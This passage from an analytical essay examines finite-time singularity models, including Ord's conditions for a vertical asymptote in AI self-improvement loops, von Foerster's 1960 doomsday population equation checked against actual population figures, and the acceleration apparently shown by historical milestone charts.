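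Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, reach a similar result for innovation by combination, the process behind Toffler's "super-machines". If any set of existing elements can combine, the number of new elements rises roughly as 2^M, where M is the number that already exist. M goes to infinity at a finite date if time is continuous, but not if the model moves in discrete steps. But their steps are all the same length, which is enough to guarantee that M stays finite at any finite date. A stronger argument has to allow for steps that get shorter.

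Ord does this with what he calls the Singularity Theorem. Let Tₙ be the time that the nth turn of the loop takes, and ΔAₙ the amount it adds to A. Then A(t) has a vertical asymptote if and only if

ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ = +∞.

The first requirement is that infinitely many turns fit into a finite time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve journeys with infinitely many stages. The generation time must approach zero quickly enough for the sum to converge, as it does for ½, ¼, ⅛, … but not for 1, ½, ⅓, …, whose terms also approach zero. The second requirement is that the gains add up to more than any finite amount. Without the first condition, only finitely many turns have happened by any given date, so the level is still finite. Without the second, the level stays below some ceiling even after infinitely many turns. With both, the level passes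 every finite value before a fixed date.

Ord gives two examples to show that neither condition can make up for the other. In one, the nth turn takes, say, 1/n of a year and multiplies the level A by 2^A. A starts at 1 and reaches 2, 8 and 2,048 in the first three turns. After the fourth, just over two years from the start, it has 620 digits. But the times 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … have no finite sum, so there is no asymptote. In the other example, the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A. These times add up to about 100.6 years, so A goes to infinity then. At year 100, about seven months before the asymptote, A has gained only about 516.

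As with the growth laws in the earlier table, the curve without an asymptote grows far faster at any level that could matter. The theorem is therefore more useful for ruling out a vertical asymptote than for comparing how dangerous the curves are.

Research may not have clean generations, because many teams work at once and their projects overlap. Ord therefore also considers an equation in which growth is continuous but depends on the level some time earlier, dA/dt = f(A(t − T)). With a fixed delay T, the level A can grow super-exponentially, but the delay still prevents a vertical asymptote.

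Taking logarithms can make super-exponential growth look exponential, but it can't remove a vertical asymptote, because if the level goes to infinity at time t*, so does its logarithm. Whether growth has an asymptote therefore depends less on the choice of scale than whether it is super-exponential.

### Limits on the loop and on the level

Ord thinks it is highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. The loops that might speed up AI research have very different lengths. Developing a successor to the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest chip patterns takes decades, designing a better method for the main stage of a model's training takes months, and rewriting the software around an AI agent can take seconds. But the quickest loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better. An agent that keeps rewriting its surrounding software would soon run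 out of improvements if the model inside stayed the same. AI might greatly shorten the slower loops, but making chips and training models would still take time.

Suppose no generation can take less than a month. The doublings in the short version of Solomonoff's model then take 24 months, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5, and one month each from then on. After four years, when speed would have become infinite without this limit, it is 64 times its starting value, and a year later it is about 262,000 times its starting value. If the minimum is one day, speed is 2,048 times its starting value after four years, and it then doubles every day.

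In this example, a minimum generation time turns a hyperbola into an exponential because each turn multiplies the level by the same factor. If each turn added a fixed amount instead, the curve would approach a straight line. If each turn multiplied the level by a larger factor than the one before, growth would stay super-exponential, as it does in the table with one-year steps.

Ord finds the fixed factor quite plausible and sketches how an explosion might then develop. At first, human researchers produce exponential growth. As AI takes over their work, the generation time falls and growth becomes super-exponential. When the generation time reaches its floor, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, until the level approaches a ceiling and growth flattens out like a logistic curve.

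Some limits on growth come from physics. The galaxy has about 200 billion stars, but nothing can travel faster than light, so the volume within reach grows at most as the cube of time, which is slower than any exponential. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. Growth might reach other limits much sooner. The best possible silicon chip or neural network may fall far short of what physics allows, and training data may lack information that a system needs. An intelligence explosion could therefore stop well below the limits of intelligence.

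A contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a 1998 online discussion, argued more generally that "a simple resistive term" can make every singularity non-singular. But this works only if the resistance eventually catches up with the growth it opposes. If the hyperbola in the last row of the six growth laws also loses 0.5% of its level every year, its asymptote moves from year 100 to about year 139. In Ord's equation, dA/dt = f(A) − f(A)²/K, the resistance catches up when f(A) reaches K, and growth stops.

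AI research could still advance too fast to manage. Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would deliver a decade of progress every year.

### Models that nobody takes to infinity

Modellers can reply that they never believed growth would become infinite. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field does, and Solomonoff wrote that infinities of this kind usually mean the equations are breaking down. Exponentials can't continue forever either, and people still find them useful. A hyperbola might describe growth well for a limited period and then fail. Because it climbs so steeply, even a short period could include a very large increase.

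This reply does justify using the hyperbola as a description. If it fits better than an exponential over the range that matters, and follows from a believable mechanism, its vertical asymptote is no reason to reject it. But how long the fit can last depends on the generation time, which is the time one turn of the real loop takes. On the curve 100/(100 − t), with t in years, each doubling takes half the time left before year 100. If one turn takes a year and at most doubles the level, growth must fall behind the curve when doublings start to take less than a year. That happens in year 98, at level 50. If one turn takes a day, the fit could last until a level of about 18,000.

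Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, goes further and defends the asymptote. He agrees that AI can't become infinitely developed, but argues that an asymptote can represent a sudden change of regime and help to predict its date. An asymptote also gives "singularity" an exact meaning, since a curve that goes to infinity passes every threshold anyone might propose. He adds that some regimes of extreme acceleration are impossible without an asymptote. This point is weak, because doubly exponential growth is also extreme but has no vertical asymptote, and his paper includes a case of it.

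The exact meaning also has a drawback, because it gives an exact date for something that won't happen. If growth leaves the curve before t*, nothing special need happen at t*. The date can still be a good estimate of when growth will hit a ceiling, but only if the exponent r is high. When r is 2, a thousandfold increase takes 99.9% of the time to the asymptote, so growth would hit a ceiling at that level only slightly before t*. When r is 1.1, the same increase takes only half the time. If growth started at 1% a year, it would then hit the ceiling five centuries before t*.

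Kendiukhov's illustrative forecast depends on the exponent in the same way. In it, human engineers improve AI by 59% a year until it matches them after ten years. AI then takes over the work of improving itself, with r equal to 2, and its intelligence reaches infinity about 2.2 years later. As with Vinge's dates, mistakes about the brain matter little, since a thousandfold error moves the date by only 15 years. But if r is 1.1 and growth starts this final stage at the same rate, the stage lasts about 22 years, and if r is 1 it never ends. Kendiukhov acknowledges that we can't tell from the trend before AI takes over how growth will depend on intelligence afterwards.

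Measurements during the explosion could not show whether growth will reach an asymptote either, because, as Ord points out, the condition for an asymptote involves the whole future of the loop. Rising returns over any finite range are some evidence for an asymptote but can't confirm it, since growth may weaken later. Growth may also recover after returns fall, so a period of falling returns can't rule an asymptote out.

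The asymptote gives even less information about what would happen instead of infinite growth. Bellina and colleagues note that simple growth models leave out the limits that would slow real growth, which makes the date "practically unrelated to any constraints or deceleration". Once growth leaves the curve, it could collapse, level off or continue as a fast exponential. At most, t* is the date by which the growth law must have failed, and the law may fail long before then.

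## What became of the dates at which earlier curves went to infinity?

People have calculated end dates for accelerating curves for more than a century, and several of those dates have passed. Henry Adams, who proposed his "Law of Acceleration" in 1904, calculated an early one in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay he dated 1 January 1909. The essay appeared posthumously in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919).

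Adams supposed that human thought changes phase, as ice changes to water and then steam, and that each phase's length in years is the square root of the previous one's. The Mechanical Phase had lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. An Electric Phase would therefore last about seventeen and a half years, until 1917, and an Ethereal Phase about four, which would "bring Thought to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921". Adams also calculated that if the Mechanical Phase ran until 2000, the next two would last 20 years and about four and a half, and thought would reach its limit about 2025; his arithmetic was correct in both cases.

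The date depends on the unit of time, whereas a real law of history would give the same date in any unit. Three hundred years is also 3,600 months, and the square root of that is 60 months, or five years. Thought reaches its limit in 1905 if the calculation is done in months, and in 1978 if it is done in decades.

Adams's phases don't lead to a vertical asymptote either. If the length of each phase in years is still the square root of the one before, the phases after the Ethereal one last about 2, 1.4 and 1.2 years, approaching one year but never falling below it. Infinitely many of them would take an infinite time, so the series fails Ord's Zeno condition. Adams got an end date only by making the Ethereal Phase the last. Most physicists had given up the ether by 1921. Adams didn't insist on his numbers and left it to physicists to find better ones.

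### The doomsday equation

Adams relied on an analogy and had no data. The best-known date of this kind was calculated from population estimates. In November 1960, *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", by Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They calculated that the number of people would go to infinity on that date if it kept growing as it had over the previous two thousand years.

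Their argument starts from the population's relative growth rate, which is the birth rate minus the death rate. Biologists often assume that this rate falls as the population grows, because animals compete for food and space. That assumption gives a logistic curve, which fruit flies in milk bottles follow reasonably well.

Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people were different because they can communicate. People form coalitions, and if these become strong enough, the whole population behaves like a single player in a game against nature. A larger population should then be better at protecting itself and improving its living conditions, so its growth rate should rise with its size. They wrote this as

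dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k),

where N is the number of people and a₀ and k are constants to be found from the data. This is the power law from the previous section with r = 1 + 1/k. Since r is above 1 for any positive k, the equation has a vertical asymptote whatever the data are. Only a very large k, which makes r almost 1, would have made the curve look exponential.

They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the best fit by least squares (leaving out the 1958 figure):

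N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the year. The value of k was 0.990, with an error of only 0.009, so r is about 2.01 and the curve is almost exactly the simplest hyperbola. The estimates typically differed from it by about 7%. For figures that reach back to the Roman Empire, this is a remarkably good fit.

The exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. In the Newsweek article *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points out that the calculated date had an error of plus or minus five and a half years. The range therefore runs from mid-2021 to mid-2032.

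The three physicists and engineers took the wider range more seriously. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years from the population figures of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 years and Napoleon to within 30. They themselves needed to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last observation, measured in time since Christ, but in population they were extrapolating from three billion to infinity. The error of five and a half years describes how closely the data fix the date, assuming the growth law continues to hold.

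Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot knew that their formula for world population didn't work at every date. It puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. It gives a population of 179 billion one year before doomsday, the date when the population becomes infinite, and reaches one person per square metre of land only in the last eleven hours. From the spring of 2025, it requires the population to double in less time than a pregnancy lasts.

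### Ahead of schedule

The formula can now be compared with 66 years of population figures. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) gives the years in which the population passed each billion up to six. The population passed eight billion in 2022 (Hart, 2026, *News just in*) and was around 8.3 billion a month before the predicted doomsday (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*). The table compares these figures with the formula and gives the average growth rates that each implies.

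| Year | Population, billions | Formula, billions | Actual growth since the row above, % a year | Formula's growth, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1804 | 1 | 0.85 | – | – |
| 1927 | 2 | 1.88 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1960 | 3 | 2.79 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1974 | 4 | 3.52 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 1987 | 5 | 4.66 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 1999 | 6 | 6.64 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 2022 | 8 | 37.3 | 1.3 | 7.5 |
| November 2026 | 8.3 | no finite value | 0.9 | – |

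Up to 1960 the actual growth rate closely matches the formula's. The population then grew even faster than the formula predicted, and Johansen and Sornette put the peak growth rate at 2.1% a year in 1970. After that the actual rate fell while the formula's kept rising, and the two probably crossed in the mid-1970s.

The size of the population alone would not have shown this for another twenty years, because the population had got so far ahead of the formula that the formula didn't catch up until the mid-1990s. Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists two articles from *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). The second title was accurate, since there were five billion people in 1987 and the formula gives 4.66 billion. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the population was still ahead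 in 1994, halfway to doomsday. The historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also interviewed, says the accuracy began to falter around 1993. Both accounts are consistent with the formula overtaking the population at about that time.

Once the formula's figures passed the actual population, the gap widened quickly. For 2000 the formula gives 6.9 billion people, when the actual population was just over six billion. For 2020 it gives 27 billion, when the actual population was just under eight billion.

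Hart points out that the population took about 48 years to double from two billion to four, and another 48 to reach eight billion. The growth rate rose during the first doubling and fell during the second, so growth was not exponential even though the doubling times were equal. Since 1974 the world has added a billion people roughly every twelve years, or about 83 million a year. This growth is nearly linear, so it is no longer accelerating even in the railway sense.

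### Why growth slowed

Death rates had fallen quickly in many countries by 1960, thanks to better medicine, sanitation and food production, while birth rates stayed high. Hart puts the world's birth rate then at 32 a year for every thousand people. Women had five children on average. They now have 2.2, and the birth rate has halved to 16 per thousand. According to the best estimates, the population will peak at 10.3 billion towards the end of this century.

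The formula leaves out a limit that appears when births and deaths are counted separately. A falling death rate can raise growth only until there are no deaths. With 32 births per thousand people and no deaths, the population would grow by 3.2% a year, a rate the formula passes in 1996. For the population to stay on the curve after that, birth rates would have had to rise well above their 1960 level and keep rising.

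Several readers wrote to *Science* to object. Von Foerster and his colleagues replied to one critic, the demographer Ansley Coale, in June 1961. The wider dispute was partly about method. Demographers built their projections from fertility and mortality, usually for separate age groups and regions. Von Foerster's group thought this left out the most important factor, people's ability to enlarge their resources by communicating, and they treated humanity as a single system. Johansen and Sornette later defended that choice by comparing it to predicting when a stressed material will break. They argue that adding up the sounds of all its tiny cracks works better than studying each crack in detail.

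The aggregate view was largely right about food. Von Foerster and his colleagues said that people had always found the technology to feed themselves, and they expected this to continue for at least three more generations. They wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but "be squeezed to death". Most of the famines that others feared from population growth did not happen. The argument was wrong to assume that better living conditions would keep speeding up population growth. As Cohen told Gibbs, von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children".

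This doesn't refute the idea that larger populations are more inventive, which economists have also used to explain growth in output. People may have kept getting better at overcoming natural limits but used the gains for something other than having more children.

### Was it meant as a forecast?

In a report on the 1960 article, Time magazine said that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population, and used the equation to draw attention to the trouble this kind of growth leads to. He wanted a control mechanism, which he called a "peoplo-stat", to hold the population at a chosen level, for example by heavily taxing families with more than two children.

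Several reassessments of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation came out as the day approached. Javier Birchenall's "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark", published in *Science*, drew a response from Luis Rocha, who had discussed the original article with von Foerster. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) credits Birchenall with recovering the model's originality, early successes and final failure, but thinks the piece misses the humour. Rocha describes the original article as a tongue-in-cheek warning. He says von Foerster wanted people to act before the limits of a finite planet forced change on them, and that his larger point was that past data are a bad guide to systems that can adapt and regulate themselves.

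The first half of this seems right. The article's subtitle makes the forecast conditional on growth continuing as before, and its last section is about how to stop that growth. The second half fits less well with the passage about Charlemagne and Napoleon, which presents past data as a rather good guide, or with the "considerable confidence" that technology would keep up for three more generations. Von Foerster may have been serious about the growth law even if the exact day was a joke.

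If the *Science* article was a warning, the world did roughly what it called for. It proposed roughly halving the birth rate and reducing the average family to just over two children, which is very close to Hart's figures for today. But there was no worldwide peoplo-stat, and it would be hard to show that the article had much influence on the change. Cohen's explanation, that people chose smaller families, doesn't depend on the article having had any.

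### A later date, and then another

Johansen and Sornette fitted the population again in 2001, with data up to 1998. They also looked at world output and stock-market indices and concluded that all of these pointed to the same critical time, 2052, give or take ten years.

Their paper acknowledges that the data fix such a date only weakly. A computer search for the best hyperbola-like curve found many different solutions that fitted almost equally well. When they fixed the date at 2030, 2040 and 2050, the later dates matched the recent figures better and the early figures worse. With the date left free, a simple power law for population gave 2078. When the paper came out, with four decades of new data, that date was 77 years away, further than the 66 years that had separated 1960 from von Foerster's doomsday.

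Johansen and Sornette tried to narrow the range by adding waves to the curve that get shorter as the critical time approaches. They give physical reasons for expecting such waves near a singularity, and the waves account for many of the ups and downs in the data. But extra parameters nearly always improve a fit, as Johansen and Sornette acknowledge, so a better match to the past is only weak evidence that the waves are real.

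Awkwardly, population growth had peaked in 1970, about 80 years before the supposed singularity and three decades before the paper. Johansen and Sornette acknowledged this, but argued that singularities never occur in reality and instead signal a coming change of regime. They saw the early peak as the rounding-off one would expect in a finite world, and suggested that humanity had already entered the transition.

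That may be a fair description of what happened to population, but if growth can turn down 80 years early and still count as agreeing with a singularity in 2052, it's hard to say what observation would count against one. The simple fit can at least be checked. It gives about 12 billion people for 2026, nearly 50% more than the actual population.

A newer model has a similar weakness, because its result depends on which years of data are used. *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model* (Zaccone and Trachenko, 2025) takes an equation from the physics of glass and makes the growth rate proportional to e^(Ky), where y is the population and K a constant. If K is positive, the growth rate rises with the population and the curve has a vertical asymptote, while if K is negative, the growth rate falls as the population rises. Growth in the decades up to 1978 gives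 a K of about 0.072 and an asymptote as early as 2053. But the figures since 1970 give a K of about −0.032 and no asymptote.

Zaccone and Trachenko present this as one equation for 12,000 years of population history. That is true in a sense, but the "constant" has to change sign when the trend does, and the equation doesn't predict when that will happen. In 1965 it would have given a date for infinity, much as von Foerster's equation did.

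### How far ahead of the date the bend came

*Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* fits world output from year 1 to 1973 with a curve proportional to 1/(t* − t)², and the best fit goes to infinity on 23 July 2005. The curve accounts for 99.86% of the variation in the data. This is less impressive than it sounds, because output was so much larger in the twentieth century than before that the fit depends mostly on the last few points. The formula puts output in 2000 at 34 times its 1973 level, when it had actually little more than doubled.

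In both cases, a curve that fitted many centuries well gave an exact day for infinity, but growth fell below the curve decades before that day. Population growth peaked 56 years before von Foerster's date. The fit to output ends in 1973, 32 years before the curve reaches infinity, and output grew more slowly after 1973 than before.

A hyperbolic curve can run into a limit long before the date at which it goes to infinity. It reaches twice its present level with half the time still to go, and four times its present level with a quarter left. Population growth began to slow at under four billion people, and the total has little more than doubled since. It slowed because people had fewer children, not because they ran out of room, and this happened while the formula still seemed to be underestimating the population.

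## Do lists of historical milestones show events coming ever closer together?

The doomsday curves described quantities, such as population. Other writers look for acceleration in a list of events. They choose the great turning points between the origin of life and the computer, much as Toffler did for his 800 lifetimes, and check whether the gaps between them shrink.

### How a milestone chart works

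Each dot on the chart is a turning point. Its horizontal position shows how long ago the event happened, and its height shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic because the dates run from billions of years ago to a few years ago.

On one widely used list, life began 4 billion years ago and cells with nuclei appeared 2 billion years later. Agriculture began 11,000 years ago, and the wheel and writing followed about 6,100 years later. The Industrial Revolution came 225 years before 2000, and modern physics and electricity came 125 years after that. Each gap is about half the time from the earlier event to 2000, so the dots lie close to a straight line.

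That list comes from Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. He gathered 302 dates from thirteen lists and combined them into 28 "canonical" milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dated to 1995. Kurzweil's 2005 book includes several versions of such a chart, titled "Countdown to Singularity". One uses Modis's milestones without the Big Bang. Another chart in the book combines fifteen lists, including ones from the astronomer Carl Sagan, the biochemist Paul Boyer, *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the University of Arizona. All five were already among Modis's thirteen.

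A straight line on this chart means growth faster than exponential, although Kurzweil calls the pattern exponential. If the gap is always half the time left until the present, the number of milestones per year is 2 divided by the time left, which is a hyperbola with its vertical asymptote at the present. Kevin Drum (2005), writing in the Washington Monthly, noticed that the chart seemed to put the Singularity "right on our doorstep", not 40 years away. Kurzweil replied by email that nobody can validly extend a chart with two logarithmic axes, and that a forecast needs a linear time axis. He did not get his own date of 2045 from this chart. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of his argument by the research group AI Impacts, finds that the argument rests largely on hardware trends.

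### A hyperbola that ends in the late 2020s

Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run history at HSE University in Moscow, plotted the milestones on an ordinary time axis. He followed a method of the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who had compiled his own list, and converted each gap between milestones into a rate by dividing one by the gap in years. A gap of a century is a rate of 0.01 milestones a year. In *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, Korotayev (2025) fitted the rate with the formula C/(t* − t)^β, where t* is the date at which the rate goes to infinity.

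| List | Events | Period | Best fit | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modis's, as Kurzweil used it | 27 | 10 billion years ago to 1995 | 2.054/(2029 − t)^1.003 | 0.9989 |
| Panov's | 20 | 4 billion years ago to 1991 | 1.886/(2027 − t)^1.01 | 0.9991 |

R² is the share of the variation a formula accounts for, so both fits are nearly perfect. An exponential fitted to the first list has an R² of only 0.28. Both exponents are so close to 1 that Korotayev treats the curves as simple hyperbolas. The dates are within about two years of von Foerster's, though Korotayev attributes much of that agreement to coincidence.

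He reads the 2029 date as a sign that development will enter a new regime and slow down for a long time, not as a point by which infinitely many milestones will have occurred. His main reason is that world population followed the same kind of curve and left it decades before the date when the curve would have reached infinity. He thinks the slowdown in technology has already begun too. Panov likewise went on to study how scientific and technological growth slows down. The historian Akop Nazaretyan took the milestone curve more literally, and wrote that the intervals between transitions would vanish around the middle of this century.

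Korotayev also sees the match with the population curve as evidence of a common law. Bellina and colleagues call this a mistake, because the population hyperbola describes the number of people, while the milestone hyperbola describes only the rate of new milestones. The total number of milestones rises much more slowly, by roughly one each time the remaining time halves.

#### What fixes the date

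The estimate of 2029 for t* depends almost entirely on the last few events in Modis's list, even though the list spans four billion years. Moving t* by twenty years would change the time remaining at the start of agriculture by less than 0.2%. The gaps between events vary from about a third to three-quarters of the time remaining, so nobody could detect such a small difference.

Those events give different estimates of t*. In the simple hyperbola, each gap is the time remaining until t* divided by C, so each gap gives its own estimate. The last three gaps in Modis's list, which begin in 1775, 1900 and 1950, give 2032, 2003 and 2042. Panov's last two give 2052 and 2027, and the 2027 estimate depends on his choice of the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991 as the latest turning point. Panov's own method gave 2004 from the same list.

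Even a copying error can change the result. Modis counted his years back from 2000, but Bellina and colleagues reprint the same numbers as years before 2020, which moves the internet from 1995 to 2015. The shift is negligible for events as old as the dinosaurs, but a curve fitted to the shifted dates would go to infinity in 2049 instead of 2029.

The high R² is also less impressive than it looks, because the gaps range from billions of years to a few decades, and on a logarithmic scale that range is much larger than the scatter around the line. Any list whose gaps stay between a third and three-quarters of the time remaining will fit almost perfectly.

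### Why the chart can point to its own date

People know more about the recent past and divide it more finely. Schmidhuber, in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), suggests that both individual memory and history books may give equal space to periods that get longer the further back they lie. The years between two and four lifetimes ago would then get about as much space as the years between four and eight lifetimes ago. A list of milestones made this way will seem to accelerate towards the date it was written.

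Suppose someone picks events 6,400, 3,200, 1,600, 800, 400, 200 and 100 years before the present, so that they are evenly spaced in the logarithm of time before the present. The gaps are 3,200 years, 1,600, 800 and so on. Each gap is half the time from the earlier event to the present, so the rate of events is 2/(now − t). This is almost exactly Korotayev's formula, with "now" in place of 2029, and the same formula results whatever date "now" is.

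A chronicler at Charlemagne's court in 800 could have made such a list from events that mattered to him. Nobody is known to have made the list below, but a learned man of the time could have known everything on it. The first two dates follow the chronology of the English monk Bede.

| Event | Years before 800 | Years to the next event | Gap as a share of time remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation, 3952 BC | 4,751 | 1,656 | 35% |
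| The Flood, 2296 BC | 3,095 | 1,543 | 50% |
| Founding of Rome, 753 BC | 1,552 | 753 | 49% |
| Birth of Christ, AD 1 | 799 | 409 | 51% |
| Sack of Rome, 410 | 390 | 187 | 48% |
| Roman mission to England, 597 | 203 | 114 | 56% |
| Muslim conquest of Spain begins, 711 | 89 | 40 | 45% |
| Pepin takes the Frankish throne, 751 | 49 | 23 | 47% |
| Charlemagne conquers the Lombards, 774 | 26 | – | – |

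The gaps are about as regular as those in Modis's list, and they shrink to zero at about 800. The chronicler could have concluded that history was about to end, or at least that great events would soon happen every week. Modern lists leave out nearly everything in the lower half of his table.

Schmidhuber suggests that a historian in 1525 might have noted Western printing around 1444, the European discovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation another 24 years after that. The second interval is half the first, and if the halving had continued, the events would have converged around 1540. Schmidhuber had found a halving pattern in his own list, which covered 40,000 years and converged on 2040. He warned readers to be skeptical of it, since he was born in 1963 and very much wanted to live to see the result.

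The plotting method adds to the effect. Every event on the chart, including the "next" one, is in the past, so no gap can be longer than the time from the event to the present, and the dots for recent events have to be low. In the essay from The Technium discussed earlier, Kelly argues that any chart with two logarithmic axes will show a singularity "now". This is too strong. If someone listed events exactly a thousand years apart, the dots would form a level line. The chart limits how high each dot can be, but the dots follow that limit only for particular choices of events.

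### Grouping, splitting and copying

Modis's method helps to produce the spacing that his chart is supposed to reveal. To combine his 302 dates, he sorted them into time buckets that get longer the further back they go. He chose the buckets so that each held one cluster of events, and turned each cluster into one canonical milestone. To get from the Big Bang to 1995 in 28 milestones, each one has to be, on average, a little less than half as far from the present as the one before. The raw lists did contain events for all these buckets, but using one milestone per bucket gives roughly this spacing.

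The milestones also differ greatly in how much they include. One of Modis's milestones combines the Cambrian explosion with the first land plants, trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles, which appeared over some 200 million years. Fire gets two milestones, one for its domestication and one for techniques of starting it. The milestone for 1950 covers nuclear energy, the transistor, the structure of DNA and Sputnik. If these were counted separately, they would be only a few years apart and the curve would rise steeply. Splitting up the early plants and animals instead would remove much of the acceleration since then.

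The thirteen lists aren't fully independent either. Modis assigned the precise dates for several of them himself. The thirteenth list is his own, and he acknowledges that the other twelve influenced it. He added it partly because, of the other twelve, only Sagan's dealt with the twentieth century, and the most recent events matter most to any forecast.

A newer version, Modis's *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covers only the last 700,000 years and uses 128 dates. These include 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which Modis checked and edited. ChatGPT was trained on other people's histories, so its milestones are hardly independent evidence. Some dates also changed a lot between versions. The 2002 version dated the appearance of *Homo sapiens* to 555,000 years ago and the taming of fire to 325,000 years ago, while the 2025 version puts fire first, at 700,000 years ago,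 and *Homo sapiens* at 300,000.

### Modis's peak and his predictions

Modis doesn't believe in a singularity. He uses the milestones to measure complexity, assuming that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. If all milestones are equally important, the complexity each one adds is proportional to 1 divided by that time. His measure of complexity is therefore equivalent to Korotayev's rate, and when he writes that complexity is growing fastest, he means that the gaps between milestones are shortest.

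Modis plotted this measure against the number of the milestone (first, second, third) instead of its date, and fitted two curves. On the exponential, each gap between milestones is about 47% of the one before. Such gaps add up to a finite time, so this exponential is the hyperbola again. Modis pointed out that it would mean infinitely many milestones arriving within 26 years. The other curve was the bell-shaped growth rate of a logistic, and it peaked around 1990. He preferred this one, partly because it fitted somewhat better and partly because the alternative seemed absurd. As *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* notes, the same data can look like the first half of a logistic curve or like a run of events that ends in a singularity.

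The two curves gave very different forecasts, which Modis revisited twenty years later in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update* (2022). The exponential curve implied milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he saw none. The logistic curve put the next milestone around 2033. The 2002 paper gave 2038, apparently because it counted from 2000 instead of from the last milestone in 1995. In 2025 he counted the emergence of AI in 2023 as this milestone, ten years earlier than forecast.

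A gap of 28 years instead of 38 is a fair result for such a rough method, and much better than the exponential's. But Modis judged his own forecast, and no rule had been fixed in advance for deciding which events count as milestones. A supporter of the exponential could nominate the smartphone (2007), CRISPR gene editing (2012) and the transformer (2017), the design behind modern chatbots, and claim three near misses. Modis recalls being told that Facebook was just as important as the internet.

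Korotayev's hyperbola, if extended past 1995, gives even more milestones, in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, each as important as agriculture or the steam engine. Modis counts only one since 1995. His count is evidence against extending the curve, which Korotayev doesn't recommend anyway, but it depends on the same personal judgement.

The logistic fit also has a problem, because its peak has moved forward with the present. The 2002 fit put the peak around 1990, and the 2025 fit puts it about seven-tenths of the way from the internet to AI, or roughly 2015. That is a shift of about 25 years in the 23 years between the papers. When Modis applied his method in 2002 to a separate list of 13 events by Richard Coren, the peak came out around 1860, and he called this "exceptionally good agreement".

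In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) still places the peak of complexity now. Modis expects the next cluster of milestones around 2050, perhaps in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. He expects this cluster to add less complexity than AI, and later milestones to come further and further apart. Anyone checking this forecast will have to decide whether further AI breakthroughs belong to the 2023 milestone or count as new ones.

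### Bias or acceleration?

Modis insisted on raising the problem of memory in a 2012 book chapter, over an editor's objections. He argues that the very greatest events are likely to be remembered. He adds that his fits depend mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for people to have forgotten anything of the highest importance. This addresses forgetting but not how events are grouped. He treats the Renaissance, printing and the scientific method as a single milestone, but someone living in 1650 might well have counted them as three.

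Korotayev relies more on the agreement between lists. He had serious doubts about both Modis's and Panov's choices of events until he saw how similar the two curves were. Modis and Panov worked without knowing of each other, and their original lists cite no source in common. Most of Panov's 30 references were Russian works, while all of Modis's were in English. For the period from 400 million to 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten milestones and Panov seven, and few of them match.

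This rules out copying between the two, but both men still looked back from about the year 2000. If people divide the past more finely as it gets closer, two independent lists from the same year should point to roughly the same date, even when their events differ. This bias explains fairly well why different events give such similar curves.

A better reply is that the long early gaps are real. For some two billion years, all life consisted of cells without nuclei, and stone tools changed very little for hundreds of thousands of years. It's hard to believe that we have missed events in those periods as large as the rise of animals or farming, even though old rocks and bones are scarcer than young ones. Long histories also don't always seem to accelerate. *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev, 2024) describes development in the young universe as slowing down for a few billion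 years. So change is almost certainly faster now than in the Stone Age. But this doesn't show that the gaps kept halving through the last few centuries, and only those centuries can fix a date for a singularity.

A researcher could test the two explanations by listing the turning points considered most important in world histories written in, say, 800, 1500, 1700 and 1900, and fitting the same curve to each list. If the acceleration comes from memory, each curve will point to a date near the year its list was written. If the acceleration is real, all the curves should point to roughly the same date in the twenty-first century.

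The two predictions differ widely. On Korotayev's curve, milestones around 800 came about once every 600 years, so an unbiased chronicler would have had at most one to report since the fall of Rome. Around 1850 they came about every 90 years. Schmidhuber's example of a historian in 1525 suggests this test, but both that historian and the chronicler of 800 are imaginary. Real lists would be messier, and religious or national histories might not rank events by anything like complexity. Early lists also couldn't precisely date the point on which milestones converge, but they would only need to distinguish 800 from 2029.

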